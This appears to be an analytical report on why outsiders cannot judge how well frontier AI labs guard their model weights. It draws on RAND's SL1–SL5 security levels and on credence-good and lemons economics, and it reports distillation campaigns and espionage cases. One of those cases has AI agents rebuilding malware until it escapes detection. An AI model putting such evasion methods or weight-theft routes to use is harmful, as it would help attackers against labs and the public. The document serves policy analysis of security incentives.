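# Hidden Security Quality: What Outsiders Cannot Know About How Well Frontier AI Labs Protect Their Models

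## What outsiders can and cannot see of a lab's security

Frontier AI developers, or labs, are the companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that train the most capable AI models. A trained model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the model performs well. The weights are stored in a file, and anyone who copies that file can run the model. Copying leaves the original in place, so the owner finds nothing missing.

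*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American non-profit research organisation RAND, explains why a model's weights matter more than a lab's other secrets. Training takes vast computing power, data and know-how. The reported computing bill was $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who steals the weights doesn't have to train the model, but does need computers to run it and knowledge of its architecture (how the weights fit together), which the thief can perhaps work out from the weights themselves. RAND put the running cost at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is about three quarters of a word), so a million dollars would buy about 150 billion words of output.

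According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence by an international group of scientists, malicious actors could also remove the safeguards from a stolen model, and they would not face the legal and commercial pressures that push companies towards caution.

A state has further reasons to steal a model. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) put the cost of a frontier training run at close to $1 billion and noted that American export controls aim to keep the necessary chips from adversaries, so stealing a finished model could be far more attractive than building one. Stealing it from the lab's servers before the public release lets a state catch up with the lab instead of staying months behind. The most capable internal models may also help with cyberattacks, weapons design or building the next model. The theft does not have to happen over the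 internet. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) describes state actors who recruit insiders or use deception to get people hired into remote jobs.

A state that steals a model's weights has the model itself, whereas distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the outputs of a better one, produces an imitation, often a good one. In autumn 2026 OpenAI accused people associated with Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of Kimi, of a distillation campaign. OpenAI said that the operators had extracted hidden reasoning from its models without compromising any database, as Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Accuses Kimi Operator China’s Moonshot AI Of Copying AI Model Reasoning* reports.

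### RAND's five security levels

Most discussion of how well labs guard their weights uses a scale from the RAND report. RAND sorted attacks into five classes by the people, time and money behind them, then defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the class of attack each should stop. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND follow-up on the theft of research ideas, uses the same classes.

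| Level | Attackers it should stop | Upper size of one such operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and skilled hackers attacking at random | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | One capable person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, and insiders such as a disgruntled employee | Ten experienced professionals, several months, $1 million (insiders have less money but start with access) |
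| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state services | 100 specialists, a year, $10 million, with state infrastructure and legal cover |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, $1 billion, with methods years ahead of public knowledge |

State attackers first appear on the scale at SL4. RAND estimates that the top cyber powers can each mount more than 100 SL4-type operations a year, but only a handful of SL5-type ones. A lab at SL3 therefore has little reason to expect that it would withstand a state service that targeted it. RAND also words its claims more cautiously towards the top of the scale, saying that an SL3 system "can likely thwart" its attackers but that an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" of them. In 2024 RAND judged SL5 to be out of reach and expected that labs would need help from the national security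 community to achieve it. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a more recent draft of a standard for that level.

Each level adds to the requirements of the one below. At SL2, the weights are stored only on servers. At SL3, authorised staff can access them only through software that makes copying hard, and the lab pays an elite outside team to attack it as a real adversary would. SL4 adds hardware that caps how fast data can leave. To use invented but realistic figures, a two-terabyte file would take about four and a half hours to send over a connection of one gigabit per second, and about six months over one capped at a megabit per second. The number of independent layers of defence also rises, from two at SL3 to four at SL4 and eight at SL5.

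RAND listed 38 ways to steal a model's weights, from exposed passwords to bribery and armed break-in, and warned that strength against one kind of attack does not make up for weakness against another. An attacker could take the weights from a single forgotten copy on a poorly guarded machine. So an outsider who learns of one impressive control still knows little about the lab's overall security level.

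### Who sees what

An expert placing a lab on this scale would ask for four things, all of which the lab keeps private. The first is a list of everyone who can access the weights. (Some of the experts RAND interviewed held that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens; others thought so deep a cut unnecessary or unworkable.) The second is the logs, which record who accessed the weights and how much data went where. The third is the results of the staged attacks, including those that succeeded, and the fourth is the lab's record of real intrusions.

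Some of the secrecy is sensible, since publishing details of the defences would help attackers. RAND accepted that labs hold information they cannot responsibly share, and Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, agreed that many details should stay confidential. As a result, they wrote, how labs build, evaluate and safeguard their systems remains "largely opaque" to users, insurers, investors and policymakers.

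**Customers** see the product and whatever the lab publishes about itself. The *International AI Safety Report* found that some developers commit to protecting weights against cybercrime syndicates and insiders, while others have made no public security commitment. A business customer can also send the lab questions and ask for certificates from outside assessors confirming that certain controls exist. It does not get the results of staged attacks, and the product works the same whether or not a foreign intelligence service has a copy of the weights.

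**Investors** may get more documents, and a large one can put questions to management. According to Asianet Newsable, Reuters reviewed an Anthropic prospectus and reported that the company's revenue grew twelvefold in 2025 to nearly $4.6 billion. There is no such figure for security against states. Investors can guess at a lab's priorities from the number of security engineers it is advertising for, though those posts have yet to be filled.

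**Regulators** can in principle compel answers. As of August 2025, according to AI Frontiers, American policymakers could not verify the measures that protect internal models from theft. Reporting duties have grown since then, as a later section describes. Governments also have intelligence services, which no other outsider has. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. An intelligence service might therefore learn of a theft by spying on the thief, before the lab found out, but it might not tell the regulator.

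**Rival labs** are probably the best-informed outsiders in the private sector. They face the same attackers, hire one another's staff, and exchange warnings through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that OpenAI used, among other channels, to share its findings on the distillation campaign. Through these contacts, labs learn mostly about attackers' methods and what new hires remember from their previous jobs, but they don't get access to a competitor's current logs.

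**The public** sees policies, adverts and the incidents that reach the press. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay from 2026, lists several of these incidents. In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and obtained information about its technology. In April 2026 unauthorised users reached Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model on limited release, through a contractor's access. Lebanon24's *بعد فضيحة إنفيديا… من يحمي أسرار الذكاء الاصطناعي الأميركي؟*, an Arabic summary of a report by Vox, adds a recording device that lay for days in an OpenAI meeting room, and a group that got into Anthropic's internal Slack messages in less than 12 hours. OpenAI said it had no indication so far that the employee under suspicion had gained illicit access to weights. None of these reports describes a theft of weights or measures how well a lab would withstand an attack by a state.

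The public also hears from former employees. NDTV's *China Already Has Spies At Anthropic And OpenAI* reports that Jacob Coxon, a former researcher at both companies, said on a podcast that he was "90% sure" Chinese spies were already inside them. He may be right, but a listener cannot tell whether the 90% reflects something he saw or a general view that vetting is lax.

Economists call this an information asymmetry, meaning that one side knows something relevant that the other cannot check. Suppose two labs publish identical security policies. At the first, 30 people can reach the weights and an outside team tests the systems by attacking them every quarter. At the second, 400 people can reach the weights and the last such test was two years ago. Each lab's managers know these facts about their own lab, but customers, investors and the public see only the identical policies. The asymmetry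 exists even if neither lab knows exactly how it would fare against an attack by a state.

### Outside estimates of where the labs stand

A few people outside or close to the labs have tried to place them on RAND's scale. Thiergart (2025) did so in *Security*, a conference talk, as co-lead of the SL5 Task Force, a group of around 40 people from across the industry working to make SL5 possible. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) gave a figure in a proposal for regulation, as did *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, an undated post on the Effective Altruism Forum. The table lists all three alongside two assessments from 2026.

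| Source | Estimate | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Thiergart, May 2025 | Most labs finishing SL2 and moving to SL3; perhaps a few starting on SL4; some much lower | Her own judgement; she noted that the levels are "not publicly stated anywhere" |
| *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, July 2025 | No company meets SL3 | A flat statement about the whole industry |
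| *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, undated | Most labs at SL2 to SL3 | A general statement that names no lab |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026*, February 2026 | No level given; security varies and may not suffice against sophisticated attackers | Labs' published commitments and research on data centres |
| *Closing the AI Security Gap*, 2026 | "Broadly equivalent" to SL3 | No source for the overall level; a footnote cites some SL4-type measures in an Anthropic risk report |

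AI Frontiers wrote that it was impossible to say exactly where each company stood. The only evidence it could cite was a line in a Google document that claimed alignment with SL2.

The estimates differ by about one level, which on RAND's definitions is the difference between stopping an attacker with $10,000 and stopping one with $1 million. Thiergart's figure probably deserves the most weight among those from 2025, because her work brings her into contact with the companies, but nobody else can retrace how she reached it. The 2026 essay is more recent and shows some of its evidence, but that evidence is what Anthropic chose to publish. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) notes that Anthropic's own risk reports claim protection only against non-state actors and unsophisticated insiders.

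The difference between the 2025 estimate of "SL2 to SL3" and the 2026 estimate of "SL3" may reflect a year's progress or, equally, two people judging differently, since RAND itself called the placing of real systems on its scale "challenging and even controversial". All of these sources are consistent with the typical lab not having reached SL4, the first level meant to stop states.

### The argument in four premises

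If outsiders can do no better than this, what does it do to the labs' incentives? The argument that it weakens them has four premises:

1. Outsiders cannot observe how well a lab would resist a state attacker.
2. Thefts of weights often stay unknown.
3. The rewards for security, such as contracts, investment and the goodwill of regulators, therefore follow claims of security.
4. Labs therefore invest less in security than they would if outsiders could see it.

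The argument depends heavily on the second premise, that a theft may never come to light. Buyers who cannot inspect a product beforehand can often still keep its maker honest, because they discover its faults later and take their money elsewhere. If a theft stays hidden, customers don't leave over it, and a lab with weak defences can keep earning the same rewards as a lab with strong ones.

Some invented figures illustrate the comparison in the fourth premise. Suppose moving from SL3 to SL4 would cost a lab $200 million a year. The lower risk of theft is worth $80 million a year to the lab, and customers would pay an extra $150 million a year for the better protection. If customers can see the difference, the move is worth $230 million a year, which exceeds its cost, so the lab makes it. If they cannot see it and believe any lab that claims it, the lab can collect the $150 million with a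 well-written policy. The defences themselves then add only $80 million, so the lab stays at SL3.

On this argument, labs have their own reasons to protect their weights, but those reasons alone must justify the whole cost of doing so. Every premise is open to dispute, and the following sections test each one.

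## Security as a credence good

Economists classify goods by when buyers learn their quality. If thefts of weights often stay hidden, which is the argument's second premise, a lab's customers may never learn how good its security is.

### Search, experience and credence

Phillip Nelson's *Information and Consumer Behavior* (1970) distinguished search goods from experience goods. Buyers can judge a search good before they pay, such as clothes they can try on. They can judge an experience good, such as wine, only by consuming it. Darby and Karni's *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973) added credence goods, whose quality buyers cannot judge even after consuming them. The paper's typical example is a repair. A driver whose car runs well after a visit to the garage still doesn't know whether it needed the new part.

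The outcome of a service doesn't prove whether the service was good or bad. *Credence Goods and Fraudulent Experts*, by the economist Winand Emons, gives several examples. New brake shoes work equally well whether or not the old ones needed replacing, and a patient who has lost a healthy appendix feels as well as one who needed the operation. A wisdom tooth can also start to hurt even though it was sound at the last check-up.

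*The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) describes two senses in which economists have used the term. In the first, buyers don't know what they need but can tell whether their problem has gone away, as with car repairs. In the second, buyers know what they want but cannot tell whether they got it, as with organic food or tuna caught without harming dolphins.

Security against states is a credence good mainly because buyers can't tell whether they have received it. A bank that uses a lab's model would prefer that foreign states not obtain the weights, but it can't tell from the model's answers whether one has. To a lesser extent, the bank also can't tell how much security it needs, since it doesn't know whether any state is after the weights, and so whether defences at SL3 would be enough.

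Buyers can judge other qualities of a lab's product. *The Economics of Consumer Information Acquisition* (1980), a survey of economists' work on the subject, recommends applying the terms to a good's attributes rather than to the whole good. The price of using a model is a search attribute, while its skill at writing code is an experience attribute, which buyers can judge after a few weeks of use. Nelson argued in *Advertising as Information* that advertising informs buyers directly about search attributes. Customers can check an advertised price against their bill, but they have no similar way to check an advertised level of security.

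### What keeps credence markets honest

Markets for credence goods can work, since people regularly buy car repairs and surgery. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) sets out the conditions under which they do. In its model, each customer has either a minor problem, which a cheap treatment fixes, or a major one, which needs an expensive treatment, and only the expert can tell which. A dishonest expert can undertreat (give the cheap treatment to someone who needs the expensive one), overtreat, or overcharge (bill for the expensive treatment after providing the cheap one).

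Either of two conditions is enough to keep experts honest:

- **Liability:** an expert cannot get away with undertreating a customer.
- **Verifiability:** customers can observe and prove which treatment they received, so an expert cannot bill them for a different one.

Prices do the rest. Where there is liability but no verifiability, experts charge one price for either treatment. They cannot undertreat, and they gain nothing by exaggerating the problem. Where there is verifiability but no liability, experts add the same profit margin to both treatments and so have no reason to prefer one. Customers can read these incentives off the price list. (The result also assumes that customers are alike, and that they buy the treatment from whoever made the diagnosis.)

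If neither condition holds, experts always provide the cheap treatment and charge the same price whatever the problem. Customers expect this and pay accordingly. Suppose, with invented figures, that a working car is worth $1,000 to its owner, that a minor repair costs the garage $200 and a major one $500, and that 30% of cars need the major repair. Giving each car the repair it needs would cost $290 on average and leave $710 for the garage and the owner to share. If every car gets the minor repair, only 70% leave in working order, so the average value falls to $700, and $500 remains after the $200 repair.

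The market can also disappear. Suppose that 70% of cars need the major repair and a working car is worth $600. If the garage gives every car the minor repair, that repair is worth $180 on average but costs $200, so nobody visits the garage. Honest repairs would have produced an average gain of $190 per car for the owner and the garage to share.

Dulleck and colleagues ran sixteen versions of a market for credence goods with 936 participants. They found that liability made a crucial difference to how well the market worked and verifiability made a minor one at best, although the two are equally good in theory. Competition lowered prices and increased trade, but without liability sellers still often provided too little.

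### Liability and verifiability at an AI lab

In this model, a lab undertreats its customers if it stays at SL3 while a state is trying to steal its weights. To hold the lab liable, a claimant would have to show that a theft had happened, that better defences would have prevented it, and that it had harmed them. If the theft stays hidden, the claimant cannot show that it happened.

Even when a theft becomes known, it may not prove that the lab's security was inadequate. Some illnesses defeat every treatment, so, as Dulleck and Kerschbamer point out, a failed treatment is weak evidence that the doctor did too little. Similarly, a state's top-priority operation could defeat a lab that had met every requirement of SL4. Delay makes fault harder to prove. A poor car repair may hold for a while, so the mechanic's liability has to cover a longer period, during which the car may break down for unrelated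 reasons. If a theft surfaces after five years, the lab will probably have replaced the systems and many of the staff involved.

Verifiability fails for a different reason. A garage can hand over the part it replaced, though this helps only customers who can recognise the part and tell that it came from their own car. A lab could show a customer the hardware that guards its weights, but the customer could not tell whether another copy sat on a less secure machine. *AI Security Priorities* proposes hardware that would enforce custody of the weights and provide a basis for verifiable commitments about who has access to them. This would come closer to the evidence a garage can offer, provided that the hardware covered every copy.

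*Information Security as a Credence Good* (Ke, Hui and Yue, 2013) studies companies that pay an outside provider to protect their systems. The provider both diagnoses the client's weaknesses and sells the protection, so it has a reason to misstate the risk. The paper finds that allowing clients to get a second opinion may not stop this, because the provider connects its clients' systems, which makes their risks interdependent. An AI lab's customers have even less information, since they normally cannot send their own expert to inspect the lab.

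Prices also cannot do for labs what they do for garages. All of a model's customers, from students to defence contractors, share the same weights and therefore the same defences, and their bills include no separate charge for security. Because a lab receives the same price whichever level of defence it provides and faces no liability, the cheaper level is more profitable.

Dulleck and Kerschbamer suggest reputation as a possible solution where neither condition holds. It had little effect in the 2011 experiment, even though buyers who got too little saw at once that they had received nothing of value. But those buyers knew only how a seller had treated them, whereas news that a state had stolen a frontier model would reach every customer within hours. The experiment therefore probably understates how much labs fear a theft that becomes public, though a theft that nobody knows about cannot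 damage a lab's reputation.

### Criminals make themselves known

Defence against ordinary criminals is closer to an experience good. Criminals want money, and many ways of getting it reveal the theft. A thief who demands a ransom has to tell the victim, and one who leaks a file for prestige tells everyone. Such attacks are common, so a lab with poor defences would sooner or later suffer one that its customers heard about.

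A state that steals a model has good reasons to keep the theft secret. A lab that doesn't know about the theft won't fix the weakness that allowed it, so the state can steal the next model the same way. The lab's government won't retaliate either. The theft is also easy to hide, because copying a model leaves the original file in place.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on people who misused its Claude models, describes both attackers who publicised their thefts and attackers who hid them. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective, took more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider and posted it on a public website to press the company for a ransom. A Russian espionage operation took over its victims' WhatsApp accounts and suppressed read receipts so that the victims would not notice it exporting their conversations in bulk.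 It also used AI agents to check whether security products had begun to recognise its malware and, if they had, to rebuild the malware until it escaped detection again.

The victims in these cases were not AI labs, and the contrast isn't perfect. Criminals also sell stolen data, and one who quietly sold a model to a state would have as much reason as the buyer to keep the theft secret. Even so, customers have a reasonable chance of learning from experience that a firm's defences against criminals are poor. A firm may also discover a break-in and conceal it, which a later section discusses.

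### What the absence of a known theft shows

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) states that there was no confirmed, publicly documented case of model weight theft as of December 2025. It notes that other breaches at leading AI companies had become public, including an infiltration of Microsoft's email systems.

The finding still appears to hold in early October 2026, since none of the incidents in the previous section was a confirmed theft of weights. A publicly confirmed theft from a leading lab would be major news, so one is unlikely to have gone unnoticed.

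How strongly this record supports a lab's claim to good security depends on how often a theft would become known. Suppose, for illustration, that someone initially estimates a 30% chance that a lab's weights have been stolen. Out of 1,000 such labs, 300 would have lost them. The table compares what happens if every thief is a state with what happens if every thief is a criminal.

| Thief | Chance that a theft becomes known | Thefts still secret | Labs with no known theft | Estimate after silence |
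|---|---|---|---|---|
| State | 5% | 285 | 985 | 285 / 985, about 29% |
| Criminal | 80% | 60 | 760 | 60 / 760, about 8% |

In general, if *p* is the starting estimate and *d* is the chance that a theft becomes known, the estimate after silence is *p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*). For state thefts, silence should barely change the estimate, whatever the starting figure. With *d* at 5%, an estimate of 60% would fall to about 59%, and an estimate of 5% would fall to just below 5%.

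The same reasoning applies to a much-quoted claim from 2024. In the "Lock Down the Labs" section of *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote that labs were "barely able to defend against scriptkiddies", meaning amateurs who use other people's hacking tools. If amateurs could easily have taken the weights of leading models, one of them would probably have boasted about it or posted the file by now. The absence of any such boast or leak is evidence against the claim, at least as it applies to weights, but it has almost no bearing on his further claim that the labs were not ready for China's Ministry of State Security.

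### How a secret theft could come out

The weak point in the example is the 5% figure, which is invented. It would be too low if stolen models could be recognized as stolen, if intelligence services leaked information, or if insiders talked.

If a company offered a stolen model to the public, researchers might recognise its characteristic errors and phrasing. This could well expose a commercial thief that had not altered the model. An intelligence service, however, could keep the model for its own analysts and hackers, leaving outsiders no product to examine.

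Even a public product that runs on stolen weights may be hard to recognise. Anthropic reports that Moonshot AI silently passed almost 300,000 customer requests to Anthropic's servers in ten days, most of them to Claude Opus. It says Moonshot presented Claude's answers as those of its own Kimi model, and that the customers thought they were using Kimi. Anthropic could investigate because the requests passed through its systems. If Moonshot had been running stolen weights on its own computers, Anthropic would have had no such requests to examine.

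A sudden jump in a rival's abilities would be another clue that it had stolen a model, but an ambiguous one. Bengio and colleagues put the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, less than a year behind the best closed ones. A rival that stole one of the best closed models would therefore be only months ahead of what was already freely available, and distillation or good research could explain a jump of that size.

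**Intelligence leaks.** Governments spy on one another's intelligence services, and officials sometimes talk to the press. This is probably the best way for a government to learn of a theft, but it is much less useful to customers, because most of the state attacks known to RAND's national security interviewees never became public. Spies' growing use of AI may make public disclosure somewhat more likely. Anthropic noticed the Russian operation because the operators used Claude, and it then published what it had seen. A careful intelligence service could avoid such exposure by running a model on its own machines, and a stolen model would be well suited to this.

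A lab's employees may complain about lax controls, as some have, but they cannot report a theft that the lab has missed. An employee who helped the thief has the strongest reasons to keep quiet. On the thief's side, more people will learn of the theft as more of them use the model, and one may eventually defect or boast, though that could take years.

Together these channels might well expose more than 5% of state thefts. If they exposed 25%, the absence of any reported theft would lower the 30% estimate to about 24%. They would have to expose nearly 60% to halve the estimate, and that rate seems far too high when an intelligence service keeps the stolen model to itself.

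The customer can learn a little by waiting. If each theft had a 5% chance of becoming public each year afterward, ten years without a disclosure would lower the estimate to about 20%. But by then the customer would have paid the lab for a decade, and the model would be long obsolete.

### Theft of weights and distillation

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) treats distillation and the theft of weights as separate security problems. Attackers who distill a model copy it through its public interface, learning from its answers and sometimes also from the scores it gives to possible next words. News reports often describe this as stealing the model, which can give the impression that thefts of weights regularly come to light.

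Distillation is much easier for a lab to notice than weight theft because it takes so many questions. Anthropic counted more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 that it attributed to Alibaba, the Chinese company behind the Qwen models. At the peak, more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts were generating nearly 3 million exchanges a day. Anthropic attributed another 23 million over the same months to Moonshot. These are Anthropic's own figures and attributions. A lab can gather this kind of evidence because every exchange passes through its servers, and it can search the records later. A thief who takes the weights needs only one successful transfer and can then use the model without the lab seeing it.

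A lab's success in catching distillers is a poor guide to whether it would catch a state copying its weights. Even a lab at SL5 would still have to deal with distillation, because it has to answer its customers' questions.

The campaigns are some indirect evidence that Alibaba and Moonshot did not have the weights of the models they were querying in mid-2026, since a company with Claude's weights would have little reason to run thousands of fake accounts to collect Claude's answers. They are weaker evidence about the Chinese state, whose intelligence services might have a copy and not share it with either company.

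## The market for lemons and harm to third parties

Customers who cannot tell a well-defended lab from a badly defended one have no reason to pay the first more. In *The Market for "Lemons"*, George Akerlof (1970) worked out what this kind of ignorance does to a market, using second-hand cars as his example ("lemon" is American slang for a bad car). Akerlof shared the 2001 Nobel prize in economics, and the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2001) called the article "probably the single most important contribution" to the literature on the economics of information.

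### Why the good cars leave

Imagine a town with twenty used cars for sale, all of the same model, age and mileage. Ten are good and worth $20,000 each to a buyer, and ten are lemons worth $10,000. The owners have driven their cars and know which kind they have, but buyers can't tell. Suppose also that each owner values the car at $2,000 less than a buyer would, so that a good car is worth $18,000 to its owner and a lemon $8,000. All twenty cars should then change hands, for a total gain of $40,000. What happens instead is this:

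1. A buyer who picks a car at random has an even chance of getting a good one. The car is worth $15,000 on average, so nobody offers more than that.
2. The owners of good cars would rather keep them than accept $15,000, so all ten withdraw.
3. Buyers realise that only lemons are left and offer at most $10,000.
4. The ten lemons sell, for somewhere between $8,000 and $10,000 each.

The buyers pay a fair price for what they get. The loss comes from the ten good cars that went unsold, whose sale would have produced half of the $40,000. Akerlof argued that the cost of dishonesty in business includes this lost legitimate trade as well as the money customers lose to cheats.

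Hidden quality drives good cars out of the market only if there are enough lemons, or if the owners of good cars value them highly enough to refuse a price based on average quality. With forty good cars to ten lemons, the average car would be worth $18,000, and the owners of good cars would be just willing to sell. In the original example, they would also sell if they needed cash and would accept $14,000.

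Akerlof's own model has a continuous range of quality, and its market disappears. In dollar terms, the cars' values to their owners are spread evenly from zero to $20,000, and buyers value each car at one and a half times as much. At a price of $10,000, owners offer every car they value at less than that. The average car on offer is worth $5,000 to its owner and $7,500 to a buyer, so the price has to fall. At $7,500, the average car on offer is worth only $5,625 to a buyer, so the price has to fall again. In general, at a price *p*, the average car on offer is worth *p*/2 to its owner and 3*p*/4 to a buyer. Since 3*p*/4 is always less than *p*, no car sells at any price, although buyers value every car more than its owner does.

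Ignorance does not do this damage when buyers and sellers share it. Akerlof showed that if owners knew no more than buyers about each car, trade would go ahead much as it does when everyone is fully informed.

He also listed institutions that counteract the problem. A guarantee moves the risk of a bad product to the seller, and a brand name lets disappointed customers retaliate by buying less in future. Both depend on the customer eventually noticing the fault, which a secret theft of weights prevents. Licensing, his other main example, doesn't, because someone other than the customer judges the quality.

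### From used cars to software

People who work in computer security often complain that bad products drive out good ones even where sellers compete. Ross Anderson's *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001) offered Akerlof's argument as an explanation. In Anderson's example, 100 good cars are worth $3,000 each and 100 lemons are worth $1,000 each. The price starts at $2,000 and drops to $1,000 once buyers see that only lemons are on offer. The complaints from people in security are suggestive, but they don't measure how much good security earns.

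Anderson thought the problem was worse when the person who chooses a product doesn't suffer if it fails. Managers often buy from big-name suppliers, even when they know the product is second-rate, because they are then less likely to lose their jobs if something goes wrong. A manager who picks a famous AI lab has the same protection, however good or bad the lab's security is.

Anderson and Moore, in *The Economics of Information Security* (2006), extended the argument from security products to software in general. This brings it closer to AI labs, whose customers mainly want something other than security. Vendors may say that their software is secure, but buyers have no reason to trust them and therefore no reason to pay more. Vendors in turn have little reason to invest. Moore (2024), in *Security Economics*, adds that developers put their effort into what buyers can judge, such as price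 and the user interface. (Another critic, in Financial Cryptography's *Ruminations on the State of the Security Nation* (2010), objects that sellers of security are as ill-informed as buyers, which the next section considers.)

Anderson and Moore also explain weak security in a way that doesn't depend on hidden quality. In many software markets one product ends up dominant, so companies benefit from launching early, attracting other developers and fixing the faults later. Security takes time and makes those developers' work harder. Moore cites Microsoft, which invested heavily in security only after Windows dominated its market, and then delivered the next version late and over budget.

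AI labs also compete to release the most capable model first. If that race is what keeps their security weak, letting customers see each lab's defences would improve security less than the lemons argument suggests, because many customers would still choose the more capable model.

### Adverse selection and moral hazard

Akerlof's used-car market is an example of adverse selection, in which the hidden fact is the type of seller or product. He found the same pattern in medical insurance for people over 65. As the premium rises, those who expect to stay healthy drop out. This leaves the insurer with sicker customers, and there may be no premium that covers their costs.

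Moral hazard concerns hidden behaviour. A driver with full insurance may take less care because the insurer can't watch. In *Information Security Economics* (2008), Anderson and Moore call the two problems hidden information and hidden action, and find both in computer networks. A router, for example, can go undetected when it drops some of the data it is supposed to pass on.

Cash machine fraud is a real example of moral hazard. When an American customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to refund the money or show that the customer was trying to cheat. British banks generally got away with insisting that their systems were secure and that the customer was mistaken or lying. They spent more on security than American banks but suffered more fraud. Anderson and Moore attribute this to carelessness among staff who knew that complaints would not be taken seriously. The size of a security budget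 can therefore be a poor measure of security.

Moral hazard fits an AI lab better than adverse selection does. The quality of a used car is largely fixed before its owner offers it for sale, whereas a lab decides every year how many employees can reach the weights and how often to pay outsiders to attack its systems. The lemons model also depends on good sellers leaving the market. A lab sells AI services, and the security of its weights is only one attribute of them. Earlier in this report, an invented lab faced a cost of $200 million a year to move from SL3 to SL4, about 4% of Anthropic's 2025 revenue. A lab that paid this and got nothing extra from customers would be less profitable, but it would be very unlikely to stop selling AI.

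The two problems also call for different remedies. If each lab's level of security were fixed, outsiders would need to identify the secure labs only once. A lab that chooses its level of effort can relax after an inspection, so outsiders have to keep watching or penalise bad results. A lab that keeps its weights in a rented data centre also faces what Moore calls "double moral hazard", in which the customer can't observe the cloud provider's precautions and the provider can't always observe the customer's.

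One idea in Akerlof's article applies to labs even if none of them leaves the market. He pointed out that when buyers judge a product by the average for its group, the returns to good quality go mainly to the group. Suppose there are five labs of equal size, and customers would pay each lab $150 million a year more if all five were at SL4. If customers know only the average, one lab that moves to SL4 alone raises what they pay each lab by $30 million. Its four rivals collect a total of $120 million for work they didn't do. The lab itself gets $30 million plus the $80 million reduction in its risk of loss, well below the $200 million cost.

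Adverse selection may still operate to a limited extent. Insecure firms are more likely to buy insurance against cyberattacks, and dubious ones are more likely to buy certificates, as a later section describes. A slow version of the lemons effect could also occur among the labs. A lab that spends 4% of its revenue on extra security has less to spend on computing, and over several years it might fall behind rivals that spent less on security.

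### Customers who believe and customers who doubt

The lemons model is hard to reconcile with the argument's third premise, that rewards follow claims of security. The premise requires customers to believe what labs tell them, but Akerlof's buyers ignore what sellers say and pay for the quality they expect. The table uses the earlier figures to compare these two kinds of buyer, for a lab that claims to be at SL4 whether or not it is. Each entry is the lab's annual gain or loss compared with a lab at SL3 that earns no premium.

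| Customers | Lab stays at SL3 | Lab moves to SL4 |
|---|---|---|
| Can see the true level | $0 | +$30 million |
| Cannot see it, and believe the claim | +$150 million | +$30 million |
| Cannot see it, and disbelieve the claim | $0 | −$120 million |

In both cases where customers can't see the security level, the lab does better by staying at SL3, so the fourth premise doesn't depend on whether customers are gullible.

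Customers' trust does affect whether the lab wants to be inspected. A lab with trusting customers earns $150 million from an unjustified claim about its security, and an honest inspection would end that income. A lab with sceptical customers earns nothing from the claim, but it would gain $30 million a year by improving its defences and proving that it had, provided the proof cost less than that. So labs should become more willing to let outsiders check their security as customers become more suspicious.

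### Harm that falls on others

An externality, a cost or benefit that falls on someone outside the decision, can lead to weak security even when buyers know exactly what they are getting. Anderson reports an example from the economist Hal Varian, in which computer users might happily spend $100 on anti-virus software to protect themselves but are unlikely to spend even $1 to stop attackers using their machines against Amazon or Microsoft. Better information about the software wouldn't change this, because the benefit goes to someone else.

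In 2017, for example, a breach at the American credit bureau Equifax exposed the credit reports of 143 million people. As Moore notes, the company didn't bear the full cost. The people whose records leaked faced a risk of fraud, and so did other financial institutions. The breach also harmed the American government, because the data included sensitive financial information about employees with security clearances.

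A state that steals a frontier model could likewise use it to attack people who have never dealt with the lab. An example with invented figures shows how this problem differs from hidden quality. Suppose security good enough to stop a state costs a lab $1 billion. It saves the lab $0.4 billion in expected losses and saves everyone else $3 billion. The investment is worthwhile for society as a whole, because it prevents $3.4 billion of harm.

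Whether the lab makes the investment depends on how much customers and investors would pay for security they could see. The table shows what the lab would gain at two possible amounts.

| | Visible security would earn $0.8 billion | Visible security would earn $0.3 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders cannot see the security | Lab gains $0.4 billion: declines | Lab gains $0.4 billion: declines |
| Outsiders can see the security | Lab gains $1.2 billion: invests | Lab gains $0.7 billion: declines |

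In the first column, the lab goes ahead only with visibility, which raises its gain from $0.4 billion to $1.2 billion, more than the cost. In the second column, the lab declines even when everyone has perfect information.

Let *C* be the cost, *L* the loss the lab itself avoids, and *R* the reward for visible security. Visibility changes the lab's decision only if *L* is less than *C* and *L* + *R* is at least *C*. In the example, *R* has to reach $0.6 billion. The $3 billion of harm to others doesn't enter the lab's calculation at all. (*R* must also exclude anything already counted in *L*. An investor who pays more for shares in a secure lab may simply be pricing in the lab's lower risk of loss.)

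This limits the fourth premise. Hidden quality reduces the lab's investment in the first column but not in the second, yet a lab whose security is hidden has the same weak defences in both. Evidence that labs are poorly protected against states would therefore not show that hidden quality is the cause. Showing that would require knowing how much customers and investors would pay for better protection if they could see it.

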